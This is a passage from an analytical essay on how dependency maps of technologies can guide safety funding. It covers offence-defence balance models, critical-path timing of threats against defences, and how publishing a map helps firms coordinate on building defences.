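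Experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible meet that condition. The feature the researchers want to produce is also the hazard, so anyone can foresee the danger of an accident or misuse before the experiment begins. But the node has to describe that feature. If the map instead used the usual name, "gain-of-function research", it would mostly mark harmless work as dangerous. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) reports a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, who found that of roughly 20,000 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, only 15 (fewer than one in a thousand) described experiments that met the US federal criteria for the dangerous kind.

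Ufimtsev's physics meets none of the conditions. Equations for scattered waves are as useful for making an object visible on radar as for hiding it, so concealment was not a defining feature. Stealth aircraft were also a jump from earlier designs rather than a small improvement on them. The United States developed them in secret, so people outside the programme had no gradual spread to observe. Sandberg's conditions therefore give the right answer in both cases.

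CFCs are a harder test. Their stability was a defining feature and caused the damage, so the first condition seems to imply that people should have seen the problem coming. But nobody proposed until 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. I would therefore tighten the condition to require that people already understand how the defining feature creates the risk. Sandberg adds a restriction that excludes much of computing and AI: evaluation works best for direct effects and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

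### Defences that make attack more likely

Knowing that a technology protects its owner isn't enough to tell whether it makes the world safer. An essay in The Course Correct criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety comes mainly from speeding up defensive technologies. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has highly contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Because the walls would contain the disease, the second neighbour no longer has that reason to hold back.

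The example is contrived, because a wall against armies wouldn't necessarily stop a disease, and the author concedes that the danger may disappear if people still cross the border. Vaccines would be a more convincing example, because an attacker that had vaccinated its own population could release a pathogen with much less risk to itself. Nielsen tends to regard vaccines as clearly protective overall, but can imagine someone disputing that in particular cases, such as vaccines developed as part of a biological warfare strategy.

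*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, since attacks are difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter them. They do less well when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be short and relatively small. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and any war is large. A new defence that shifts the advantage only part of the way from attack to defence could therefore leave both states worse off. I doubt that this applies to pathogens, where an advantage for attack gives no reason to expect a small war, but it is a real problem for the assumption that every step towards defence is an improvement.

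In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to build than to defend against. In such cases, even if everyone agrees on which technologies are defensive, the defence may still be too weak.

### How the balance moves as both sides invest

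The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that it can change because both sides spend more, even if nobody invents anything.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*. If the two search independently, the defender has missed each of the attacker's finds with probability 1 − *D*/*N*, so the number that the attacker can exploit is on average

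*S* = *A* (1 − *D*/*N*)

A tool for finding software flaws can help attackers at first and defenders as it improves, even if both sides use it equally. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal effort. If each finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100.

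Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in ground invasions too. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate on a thinly guarded stretch of the border, but large enough armies leave no stretch thinly guarded. They expect the same pattern wherever a defender can eventually cover every weak point and wins at any point it covers fully. In software, the pattern assumes that nobody adds new flaws faster than the defender can find them. It also assumes that defenders invest, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. If *D* stays at zero, the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

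Missile defence probably never reaches the second stage, because interceptors launched in huge numbers would interfere with each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missiles fired at a warship. If the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among *A* missiles, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, an average of *A* (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*) missiles get through. Their version also accounts for missiles that get past the interceptors but miss the ship. With equal numbers on both sides and *P* at one half, an average of 5 out of 10 missiles get through, and 50 out of 100, so growth on both sides helps the attacker.

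This formula also helps to explain the dispute about Reagan's shield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 interceptors that each work half the time. If its rival launches 1,000 missiles, 500 get through, and the shield saves almost nobody. If the country strikes first and leaves its rival with 100 missiles, it can fire ten interceptors at each, and an average of about 0.1 missiles get through. The shield is therefore excellent against retaliation, even though it is nearly useless against a surprise attack. In reality a decoy might fool all ten interceptors at once, but the rival's generals couldn't be sure of that.

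*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it further towards defence either way. But the software model implies that the same investment can push the balance in either direction, depending on how much both sides have already spent, so a funder needs some idea of that spending.

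Forecasts of the offence-defence balance have a poor record. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the balance towards defence. They think that growth in an existing capability is easier to analyse than a new capability, because armies work out the tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error. This agrees with Sandberg's condition about small steps, and again suggests that the most novel nodes are the hardest to judge.

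### What to record in place of a label

Garfinkel and Dafoe define the offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. A mapmaker could likewise record protection for a pair of nodes, a technology and a threat, and state who holds the technology. The entry for missile interceptors would then show that they can protect a city against a few missiles from a small power, but that they weaken a rival's ability to retaliate when a nuclear superpower holds them. A funder could see which of these effects applies to a given project.

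The map should also show how much experts disagree, which an average would hide. Suppose ten experts each estimate the probability that a technology will reduce a certain risk. The average is 60 per cent if all ten say 60, but also if five say 95 and five say 25. In the first case, none of them knows much. In the second, the two groups may have different owners or opponents in mind, and the mapmaker can ask them and, if so, split the entry in two. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people from diverse backgrounds, so each estimate also needs a date.

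A record of disagreement could also help funders avoid harmful projects that look protective. Sandberg points out that a worthwhile protective project can go ahead even when most funders wrongly reject it, because it needs only one. The same is true of a harmful project that looks protective. If ten funders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of funding it by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. A funder who could see that the other nine had turned it down, and why, would have a reason to reconsider.

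## How does a map show which defensive work to do first?

A map of dependencies can show what to fund only once somebody has estimated how long each step will take. With those estimates, a funder can calculate when a threat and its defence will each arrive, and which steps would bring the defence forward if finished sooner. The most useful step to speed up is often not the one that looks most important on the map.

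### When each node arrives

Work on a node that needs all of its prerequisites can't start until the last one is ready. Where any one will do, work can start as soon as the first is ready. Möhring, Skutella and Stork (1999), in *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*, call these AND and OR constraints. If a node takes *d* years to build once its prerequisites allow, it arrives at

- *d* + the latest arrival among its prerequisites, if it needs all of them
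- *d* + the earliest arrival among its prerequisites, if it needs only one

The rule assumes that people can work on everything at once. *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (Happach and Schulz, 2020) studies a single machine that does one job at a time, for which the rule's dates are only lower limits. Technologies that compete for the same few specialists are in a similar position and will arrive later than the rule implies. Finding the best order for the jobs is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case.

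The critical path to a node is the chain of prerequisites that determines the earliest date the node can arrive. An ordinary project needs every task, so its critical path is the longest path through the project, as described in *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling advice from the US Government Accountability Office. When a map contains alternatives, a mapmaker can find the critical path by working backwards from the node. If a node needs all its prerequisites, the path goes back to the one that arrives last. If it needs only one, the path goes back to the one that arrives first, and *Makespan Minimization with OR-Precedence Constraints* (2019) uses this rule to trace the chain that holds up a job. A step off the critical path has slack, meaning that it can slip by some amount without delaying the node.

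By applying the rule to both a threat and its defence, a mapmaker can calculate the exposure window between them. (Cryptographers make a similar comparison, called Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace codes that a quantum computer could break.)

### An example with two routes to the threat

Suppose that work starts today on four capabilities. A takes 3 years, B takes 4, and C and E take 5 each. The threat takes another 2 years to build once people have either E or both A and B. The defence takes another 3 years once they have both A and C. A is therefore a shared prerequisite, a capability that both the threat and its defence depend on, although people can also build the threat from E without A.

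The route through A and B produces the threat in year 4 + 2 = 6, and the route through E produces it in year 5 + 2 = 7, so the threat first arrives in year 6. The defence arrives in year 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves a window of two years. The table shows what happens when the timing of one or two steps changes.

| Change | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
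| A 2 years sooner | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| C 2 years sooner | Year 6 | Year 6 | None |
| C 3 years sooner | Year 6 | Year 6 | None |
| C 3 years sooner and A 1 year sooner | Year 6 | Year 5 | None |
| B 3 years later | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| A 2 years later | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year |
| A 3 years later | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 years |

Speeding up A by two years does not bring the defence forward, even though the defence needs A and A is the quickest of the four to finish, because work on the defence cannot start until C is ready in year 5. C is on the critical path, and speeding it up by two years closes the window. Speeding up C by a third year gains nothing on its own, because the defence then has to wait for A. The defence moves to year 5, a year before the threat, only if A also arrives a year sooner. The value of speeding up a step therefore depends on which other steps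 people have already sped up, so a funder has to recalculate the critical path after each change.

Delaying B by three years delays the threat by only one, because the route through E is still open. Delaying A by two years also delays the threat by one year, and it doesn't delay the defence, because A has two years of slack on the defence's route and only one on the threat's. A third year of delay to A would hold up the defence by a year and undo the gain. Depending on the rest of the map, it may be best to speed up a shared prerequisite, slow it down or leave it alone. This arithmetic doesn't justify deliberately delaying one unless planners can date the steps to within a year.

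Extra money doesn't shorten every step equally. Ten laboratories can run a thousand separate tests in about a tenth of the time one laboratory would need, but they can't work on ten stages of a theory at once if each stage depends on the one before. A mapmaker should therefore record how long each step is likely to take, how much it could be shortened, and at what cost.

### When the dates are uncertain

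Nobody knows such dates exactly. Suppose that the threat's date and the defence's date each follow a normal distribution around the calculated year, with a standard deviation of two years, and that they vary independently. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 years, and the chance that the defence comes first is

Φ((*T* − *D*) / 2.8)

where *T* and *D* are the calculated dates and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the start, that chance is 24 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent after speeding up C by two years, and to 64 per cent after speeding up C by three years and A by one. The first two years of acceleration add 26 percentage points, and the next two add 14.

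Bringing a defence forward by one year matters most when the defence and the threat are expected at about the same time. If they would otherwise arrive together, the year adds 14 percentage points to the defence's chance of coming first, compared with less than a tenth of a point if the defence is ten years behind. In the second case, the year still shortens the time the threat exists without a defence, which may be reason enough to pay for it, but the defence will almost certainly still arrive after the threat.

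These percentages are too optimistic because the calculated dates ignore the effect of uncertainty at a node with several prerequisites. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a milestone that depends on two tests, each with a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36 per cent, and adding a third test with the same odds reduces it to 22 per cent. One milestone for a US Coast Guard ship had 57 paths leading into it. If each path independently had a 99 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all of them would be was 56 per cent. GAO's *Path Convergence* points out that the problem is less serious when most prerequisites have plenty of slack.

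Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If a threat has two independent routes, each with a 60 per cent chance of being complete by some date, the chance that at least one is complete is 84 per cent. Uncertainty therefore tends to delay a defence with several prerequisites and bring forward a threat with several routes. In the example, if each of the threat's two routes has a standard deviation of two years, the threat arrives on average in about year 5.3 instead of year 6. If A and C are equally uncertain, the defence arrives on average in about year 8.4 instead of year 8. The average gap grows from two years to about three, even though the estimates for the individual steps have not changed.

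Shared prerequisites also undermine the assumption that the two dates vary independently, because a difficulty with a shared prerequisite can delay both the threat and the defence. The gap between the dates then varies less than it would if they were independent. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the gap's standard deviation from 2.8 years to 2. This lowers the chance that the defence comes first from 24 to 16 per cent at the start, but raises it from 64 to 69 per cent after all the acceleration. The correlation therefore makes the order that the map predicts more likely, whichever order that is.

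But a delay to a shared prerequisite doesn't always affect both sides. If A takes eight years, the defence is delayed until year 11. The threat arrives through E in year 7, so the window doubles to four years.

According to GAO, Monte Carlo simulation is an accepted way to handle these problems. A computer picks a random duration for each step from its estimated range, calculates every arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the defence comes first estimates the chance of that order. Each run uses the same date for A in both calculations, so the simulation accounts for shared prerequisites. Exact answers are much harder to get. *Exploiting Partial Correlations in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that even when durations are independent, calculating a project's expected length exactly is intractable for large networks. A safety map with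 a few dozen nodes is easy to simulate, and the main difficulty is choosing believable ranges and including all the routes.

### Building one route or blocking them all

People can build a defence by completing just one route, but to stop a threat they have to block every route to it. In the example, stopping the threat means blocking E and either A or B, and blocking A would also prevent the defence. Each additional route makes the threat harder to stop. If regulators have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, their chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent. They also have to know about all five, and maps drawn from the historical record tend to show too few.

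Some routes to catastrophe skip the step that a regulation targets. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risks, diagrammed how risky research could lead to catastrophe. In the obvious route for an engineered pathogen, researchers develop it, the information spreads, and somebody else makes and releases it. Limits on what scientists publish could block that route, but they wouldn't prevent the researchers from releasing the pathogen themselves or stop it from escaping from their laboratory by accident.

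Delaying a threat is more feasible than stopping it, and having several routes doesn't always help whoever is building it much. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a fictional country trying to build its first nuclear weapons and outsiders trying to slow it down. The outsiders can delay a limited number of tasks. The country then sees the delays and picks the fastest remaining plan, switching to another technology if necessary. The project takes 260 weeks without interference and 348 with two well-chosen delays. If the country doesn't notice the delays, the project takes 356 weeks, so adapting saves only eight. Every route includes a similar step that outsiders can delay, so the country is vulnerable whichever technology it chooses.

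Brown and colleagues also show that the best task to delay may lie off the critical path. In a small example, delaying any one critical task holds up the project by two weeks. Another task has two weeks of slack, but outsiders can delay it by six, which holds up the project by four. A funder who wants to speed up a defence that needs every task has less choice, because finishing a task off the critical path sooner doesn't bring the defence forward. If there is an alternative route to the defence, though, speeding it up enough can make it the critical path.

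Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, used a hand-drawn dependency map to choose which technologies to speed up. The map has three routes to AI with human-level abilities. People could write it from scratch, base it loosely on the brain, or emulate a particular person's brain in a computer. Eth considered emulation the safest, since the copy would keep human values such as compassion, and AI loosely based on the brain the most dangerous. All three routes need powerful computers, and both brain-based routes need neuroscience, so speeding up computing or neuroscience wouldn't clearly favour emulation. But Eth argued that emulation would probably also need nanoscale probes to record activity inside living brains, while AI loosely based on the brain might not, so faster work on the probes would favour emulation.

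The probes would also help brain-inspired AI arrive before AI written from scratch, which Eth did not want. Eth answered that emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive close together, and AI written from scratch at a time further from both, so the probes were more likely to change the order of those two brain-based technologies. The arithmetic for close races supports this if Eth was right about the dates. But machine learning has since advanced so quickly that better probes now seem unlikely to let emulation come first.

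The recommendation also depends on a single arrow. As Eth acknowledges, Sandberg and Bostrom had argued that people could achieve emulation without nanotechnology, by scanning preserved brains with many automated machines and running separate experiments on neurons. If so, the safest route would not need the probes. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also warns that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI based on the brain, before emulation succeeded.

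Eth gives several reasons that don't depend on the probes for speeding up safeguards rather than slowing the risky work. Far fewer people work on safeguards, so each extra person makes a larger difference. Vested interests make risky technologies hard to slow, and campaigning against the technologies could lead people in the field to dismiss all safety concerns as alarmist. Careful developers are also the most likely to stop voluntarily, which would leave the work to less careful ones.

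### Defences that nobody can build until the threat exists

When the threat is a prerequisite of the defence, the exposure window can't be shorter than the time it takes to build the defence after the threat arrives. But people can complete the other prerequisites in advance. Suppose a pathogen appears in year 6, and a vaccine takes one year to make once a sample of the pathogen and a suitable factory are available. If the factory is ready in year 9, the vaccine arrives in year 10 and the window is four years. Having the factory ready by year 6 reduces the window to one year, but having it ready even earlier doesn't reduce the window further.

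Delaying the pathogen also shortens the window by giving people time to prepare, but once they have finished preparing, further delay doesn't make it any shorter. If the pathogen appears in year 9 instead of year 6, the vaccine still arrives in year 10, so the window falls to one year. If it appears in year 12, the vaccine arrives in year 13 and the window is still one year.

A mapmaker can often find more work to do in advance by dividing a defence into smaller nodes. A single "vaccine" node depends entirely on having a sample of the pathogen. Splitting it up shows that researchers can develop manufacturing methods, trial networks and designs for related pathogens beforehand, and need the sample only for the final steps. Convergence Analysis classes the ability to make treatments quickly as mitigation rather than prevention, because it might keep an outbreak from becoming a pandemic but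 probably wouldn't prevent the first deaths.

Where a map has an arrow from a threat to its defence, building the threat sooner helps only if it shortens the defence's critical path by more than it brings the threat forward. Some people take such an arrow as a reason to build the threat sooner, under controlled conditions, so that work on the defence can begin. In AI, they argue that researchers need powerful systems to study before they can learn to make such systems safe. Suppose a defence needs twenty years of theoretical work, in which each stage builds on the last, and then a year of tests on the dangerous system. If the system arrives in year 20, the window between threat and defence is one year. If developers build it five years sooner and the theory still takes until year 20, the window grows to six years.

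New threats may also arrive faster than people can respond to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in AI capabilities with the time needed to assess each one and put a response in place. Safeguards may still be adequate when responses take longer than the time between changes, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can postpone a release. The backlog can also stay steady if enough teams work in parallel. If a change comes every year and each response takes three years, those teams will always have about three unfinished responses, whereas a single team handling one change at a time will have finished only ten responses after thirty years, with about twenty changes waiting. For a threat that keeps changing, a funder may therefore gain more from additional teams than from a faster response to any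 one change.

### What everyone else is building

In the calculations so far, everyone else's work is fixed. A toy game used by AI safety researchers adds other players with their own aims. The players unlock technologies on a tree, and they unlock a technology faster when it is more strongly linked to those they already have. Some of the most advanced technologies are safe versions of superintelligent AI, and others are dangerous versions. As soon as anyone unlocks either kind, the most impatient developers start to build it. The player wins if a safe version comes first. Some of the other players want the same thing but are hard to coordinate with. Others want to unlock as much as possible, make a profit, or reach the nearest version of superintelligence, safe or not.

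A player with enough resources should take the shortest path that reaches a safe version of the technology without passing too close to a dangerous one. A weaker player can't choose the field's direction, so it should instead predict where the field is heading and do research that would favour the safe version once the field gets there. Most charitable funders are probably in the weaker position, because their budgets are small compared with industry's.

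In the game, a technology is good if unlocking it for free would raise the player's chance of winning, whoever unlocked it, given the state of play and what the other players will do. It is bad if this would lower that chance. A technology is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad future technologies. In the ordinary sense, nuclear technology is dual-use because people can use it directly for either electricity or bombs, whereas the game's definition depends on what people could build next.

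Capability A in the earlier example is dual-use in this sense. That is a good reason to calculate how getting A sooner would change when the threat and the defence arrive, but it doesn't settle whether to fund A. If everyone were given A today, neither the threat nor the defence would arrive any sooner. If people had already sped up C by three years, giving everyone A today would bring the defence forward from year 6 to year 5 and leave the threat where it was. If B already existed, the threat would be due in year 5, and giving everyone A today would bring it forward to year 2 without speeding up the defence.

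A funder should also ask who else would want the technology and what they would do with it. For example, a researcher might try to make AI systems handle unusual inputs better, as one part of a safety plan. Other developers could use the result to sell more capable systems and ignore the rest of the plan. A less worrying possibility is that others would have finished the work at about the same time anyway, in which case the funding has changed little, for better or worse.

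### Quick returns and later ones

Some capabilities help with many defences but are of little use until other capabilities exist. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied when it is worth acquiring such capabilities early. They treated innovation as collecting components that combine into products, and used three datasets: 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools.

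A component's usefulness is the number of products that somebody can make with it, given the other components they already have. Its valence is the average number of components in the products that contain it. High-valence components tend to be of little use at first, because people usually lack something else that the product needs, but their usefulness grows faster. When the number of components that somebody has rises from *n* to *n′*, the expected number of products that contain a given component and have *s* components in total grows by a factor of about

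(*n′* / *n*)^(*s* − 1)

Tripling the collection therefore triples the number of two-component products, but multiplies the number of five-component products by 81.

For example, in a kitchen with 127 ingredients, Fink and colleagues could make 89 recipes with cocoa and 43 with cayenne. With all 381 ingredients, they could make 4,801 with cocoa and 7,950 with cayenne, because recipes with cayenne tend to have more ingredients. Using only the recipes from the small kitchen, they predicted that cayenne would overtake cocoa. The predicted numbers were less than half the true ones, but the order was right, which is what someone choosing between two components needs to know.

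They then compared two strategies. A short-sighted strategy always acquires the component most useful now, and a far-sighted one acquires the component that will be most useful later. For words, the two gave almost the same results, because the most useful letters hardly change as the collection grows. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy produced about twice as many at first, but the far-sighted one later produced twice as many. For software, the short-sighted strategy was ahead by a factor of about ten early on, but the far-sighted one later overtook it. Both strategies did better than acquiring components in alphabetical order.

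This suggests that the best choice for safety funding depends on how soon the threat will arrive. If the threat is five years away, a capability that is useful only in combination with twenty others will probably come too late. If it is thirty years away, that capability may be a better investment than anything that gives an immediate result. But the data come from words, recipes and software, and the model leaves out how long each component takes to develop, so it supports only the general idea.

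A more serious limitation is that the model maximises the number of products, not safety. The number of products can't be a proxy for safety, because some products are threats, although Fink and colleagues defend it as "a proxy for maximising any reasonable property of them". A strategy that leads to ten times as many products may lead to ten times as many weapons. To adapt the model, a mapmaker would have to count only defences against particular threats, weight them by how much harm they prevent, and subtract the harm from any threats that the same component makes possible. Components with high valence would need the most scrutiny, because nobody can yet foresee most of the combinations that will use them.

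## Why would a public map change what developers build?

Finding the step that holds up a defence is useful only if somebody then takes that step. Every developer who reads a map already has a budget, customers and plans, and may have good reasons to leave the step to someone else. Publishing the map could change those reasons in four ways:

- Someone who would profit from removing a neglected bottleneck learns that it exists.
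- Firms that make complementary parts of a defence can count on each other, so neither has to fear ending up with a part that is useless on its own.
- Developers can better predict future demand for a defence, or a future law that requires it, and so start work earlier.
- Funders get definite targets for grants, prizes and promises to buy.

Making a map public adds little when its purpose is to reveal a bottleneck. In the earlier example, work on the defence had to wait for capability C until year 5. If an instrument maker could finish C sooner and sell it at a profit, the mapmakers could phone the company and tell it about the need. The only advantage of a public map is that they don't have to know whom to call. Publicity itself matters when firms have to count on each other, because each firm's decision depends on what it thinks the other knows.

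### What a public announcement adds

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think nobody else knows until one of them says it aloud.

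The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). In his account, it rests on something that everyone can observe, which gives each person reason to believe the fact and to believe that the others have the same evidence. *Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines it as a chain in which two people both know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Lewis's version makes it easier to see how a map could create common knowledge. If the mapmakers present it at a meeting that all the developers attend, the meeting is the shared evidence, and nobody has to think through the chain.

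A public statement can change what people do even if everyone already knows it. Suppose two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, then rings a bell repeatedly until anyone messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realized that they were the messy one, and wiped their face at the first ring. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. Similarly, a map that specialists find obvious may still be worth publishing.

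### Two firms that need each other

Suppose a pathogen detector has two halves, a sampler and a reader, and a different firm can make each. Each half costs its maker 2 (in millions of dollars, say), and each firm gains 5 only if both halves exist. If both build, each ends up 3 ahead. A firm that builds alone loses 2. A firm that thinks the other will build with probability *p* can expect to make

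5*p* − 2

by building, so it builds if *p* is above 0.4.

Suppose each firm initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will build. Building would then lose 0.5 on average, so neither builds, and each is right to hold back. A consultant then sends each firm a confidential copy of a map on which the sampler and the reader are the only missing pieces. Neither firm knows that the other has a copy, so neither has a reason to raise its estimate. Even if the sampler firm then finds out that the reader firm has the map, it still has no reason to build. The reader firm doesn't know that the sampler firm has a copy, so it still puts the chance at 30 per cent and won't build, and the sampler firm can work this out.

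If managers from both firms are in the room when the mapmakers present the map, they can skip all these levels. Suppose each firm now thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will build. Building is then worth 1.5 on average, so both build.

Strict common knowledge may be impossible to achieve, since someone at the meeting may not have heard the message. But these firms need only what game theorists call common *p*-belief, in which everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that the message is true, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. For these two firms, any *p* above 0.4 can support building. The required confidence rises with the cost. If each half cost 4, each firm would have to be more than 80 per cent confident that the other would build its half.

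People seem to treat public messages differently from private ones. In an experiment reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants could work alone for a certain profit or choose to work with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when the experimenters broadcast the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger told both partners or each found out separately. CASBS, a social science centre at Stanford University, describes a soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings.

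People also make mistakes about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants short stories in which two people learned of an event such as a car crash. When the characters had witnessed it together, participants judged arbitrarily long chains of "she knows that he knows" to be justified 63 per cent of the time. When one character had learned of it without the other's knowledge, participants still did so 23 per cent of the time. A developer who overestimated shared knowledge in this way would assume that everyone had read a map that only a few people had seen, and might build half of a defence while nobody built the other half.

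Advertisers pay for common knowledge. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2003) discusses Apple's use of a Super Bowl commercial to introduce the Macintosh in 1984. The Macintosh was incompatible with other personal computers, so a buyer would have little software and few people to exchange files with unless many others bought one too. Viewers of the commercial learned about the computer and knew that a huge audience had heard about it too. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argued that this is why makers of such "social" goods tend to advertise on popular and expensive shows. Makers of batteries, which work just as well if nobody else buys them, have less reason to pay extra for a large audience. This evidence concerns quick purchases, and a firm deciding whether to spend five years building half of a detector will probably want more reassurance than knowing that its rivals have seen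 the same map.

### Why public estimates carry extra weight

Firms can sometimes coordinate without an announcement. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) analyses games in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of something that affects everyone's payoff. Suppose the sampler and the reader cost the same, but neither firm is sure how much. Each firm has its own estimate and knows that the other has one too. With no other information, a firm thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below. A firm on the borderline between building and not building therefore puts the chance that the other will build at one half. For that firm, building breaks even at a cost of 5 × ½ = 2.5, so each firm builds if its estimate is below 2.5.

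In the first example, where the cost is 2, two firms with accurate private estimates would build without a public map if each knew that the other was also considering the project. The map helps if they don't know that. It can also help with more expensive defences. If each half costs between 2.5 and 5, both firms would gain if both built, but they won't build on private estimates alone.

Now suppose that mapmakers publish their own estimate of the cost, *m*, which is much less accurate than the firms' estimates. Its typical error is 1, while each firm's is 0.3. A sensible firm combines the two and gives the published figure only about 8 per cent of the weight. In the model used by Morris and Shin, a firm then builds if its combined estimate is below a cutoff *c* that satisfies

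*c* = 5 Φ(*k* (*c* − *m*))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and *k*, about 0.22 here, depends on how accurate the estimates are. The right-hand side is the gain of 5 multiplied by the probability a borderline firm assigns to the other firm building. If the published estimate is well above the cutoff, the other firm probably has a high estimate too, so the probability is below one half.

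If the mapmakers publish an estimate of 1.5, the cutoff rises from 2.5 to about 3.2. A firm that estimates the cost at 3 from its own tests would lower its combined estimate to about 2.9 after reading the map. That is below the new cutoff, so it builds. If the mapmakers had sent it the same figure in confidence, its estimate would have fallen by the same amount, but it would have had no reason to think the other firm was more likely to build, so it wouldn't have built.

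Morris and Shin call this extra influence the publicity multiplier. It is how far a private estimate has to move to offset a change in the public one, divided by how far it would have to move if firms didn't care what others did. In this example, the multiplier is about 10 for a firm on the borderline at a cost of 2.5. Morris and Shin use the same effect to explain why conference-call briefings to hundreds of people move financial markets more than one-to-one briefings with the same content.

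The multiplier is just as strong in the wrong direction. If the mapmakers publish an estimate of 3.5, the cutoff falls to about 1.8. A firm that estimates the cost at 1.9 from its own tests would revise that to about 2 and give up, even though both firms would make 3 if they both went ahead. Mapmakers who rely on weak evidence to mark a defence as probably too difficult could therefore stop work that better-informed developers would have done.

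A more accurate public estimate doesn't remove the problem. Once its typical error falls below about 0.7 in this example, some published figures allow two stable outcomes. Either both firms build because each expects the other to, or neither builds because neither expects the other to. At those figures, publishing the cost doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Mapmakers can address this by also publishing who has committed to build each node, since a list of missing parts doesn't show whether anybody intends to make them.

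### Four firms that would each rather wait

Other defences benefit the group but leave the firm that builds them worse off, and no announcement can solve that problem. Suppose each of four firms can build a component that costs it 2 and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 1.5. Each component gives the four firms a total benefit of 6 for a cost of 2, so the group gains 4. But the builder gets back only 1.5, so it loses 0.5.

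Whatever the other three firms do, a firm does 0.5 worse by building than by waiting. If the others all build, it gets 4 by building and 4.5 by waiting. If none of them builds, it loses 0.5 by building and nothing by waiting. Better information about the others therefore wouldn't change its decision. All four firms can read the same map, agree with every arrow on it, know that the others agree, and still build nothing, which leaves each with zero when each could have had 4.

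According to Chwe, people in a coordination problem already want to take part if others do, so they need only the right knowledge about each other, whereas solving a free-rider problem like this one requires changing people's motives. A subsidy of 0.6 for each component would be enough. It would cost 2.4 if all four firms built, and a levy of 0.6 on each firm would pay for it, leaving every firm with 4. A legal duty to build would also work if the penalty for refusing were above 0.5.

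Public knowledge can still help indirectly. Chwe points out that getting people to support a system of penalties is usually a coordination problem too, because each person wants to help enforce it only if others do. Four firms, or four governments, that have all seen the same map may find it easier to agree on a levy and on which components it should pay for. Chwe also mentions that when people deal with each other repeatedly, others may refuse to cooperate later with those who free-ride now. A public record of who promised which component would make free riders easier to spot.

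### Which case do real defences resemble?

The effect of a public map depends on whether a part is useful by itself and on who benefits from it. Adopting a new method of encrypting messages is mostly a coordination problem, because the sender and the receiver both need it and both want their messages kept private. Screening DNA orders is closer to the case of the four firms. Sandberg proposes better screening to stop people from ordering the genetic material for a pathogen. But a company that screens its orders has to pay for the screening and may lose customers to one that doesn't, while most of the people it protects will never buy DNA.

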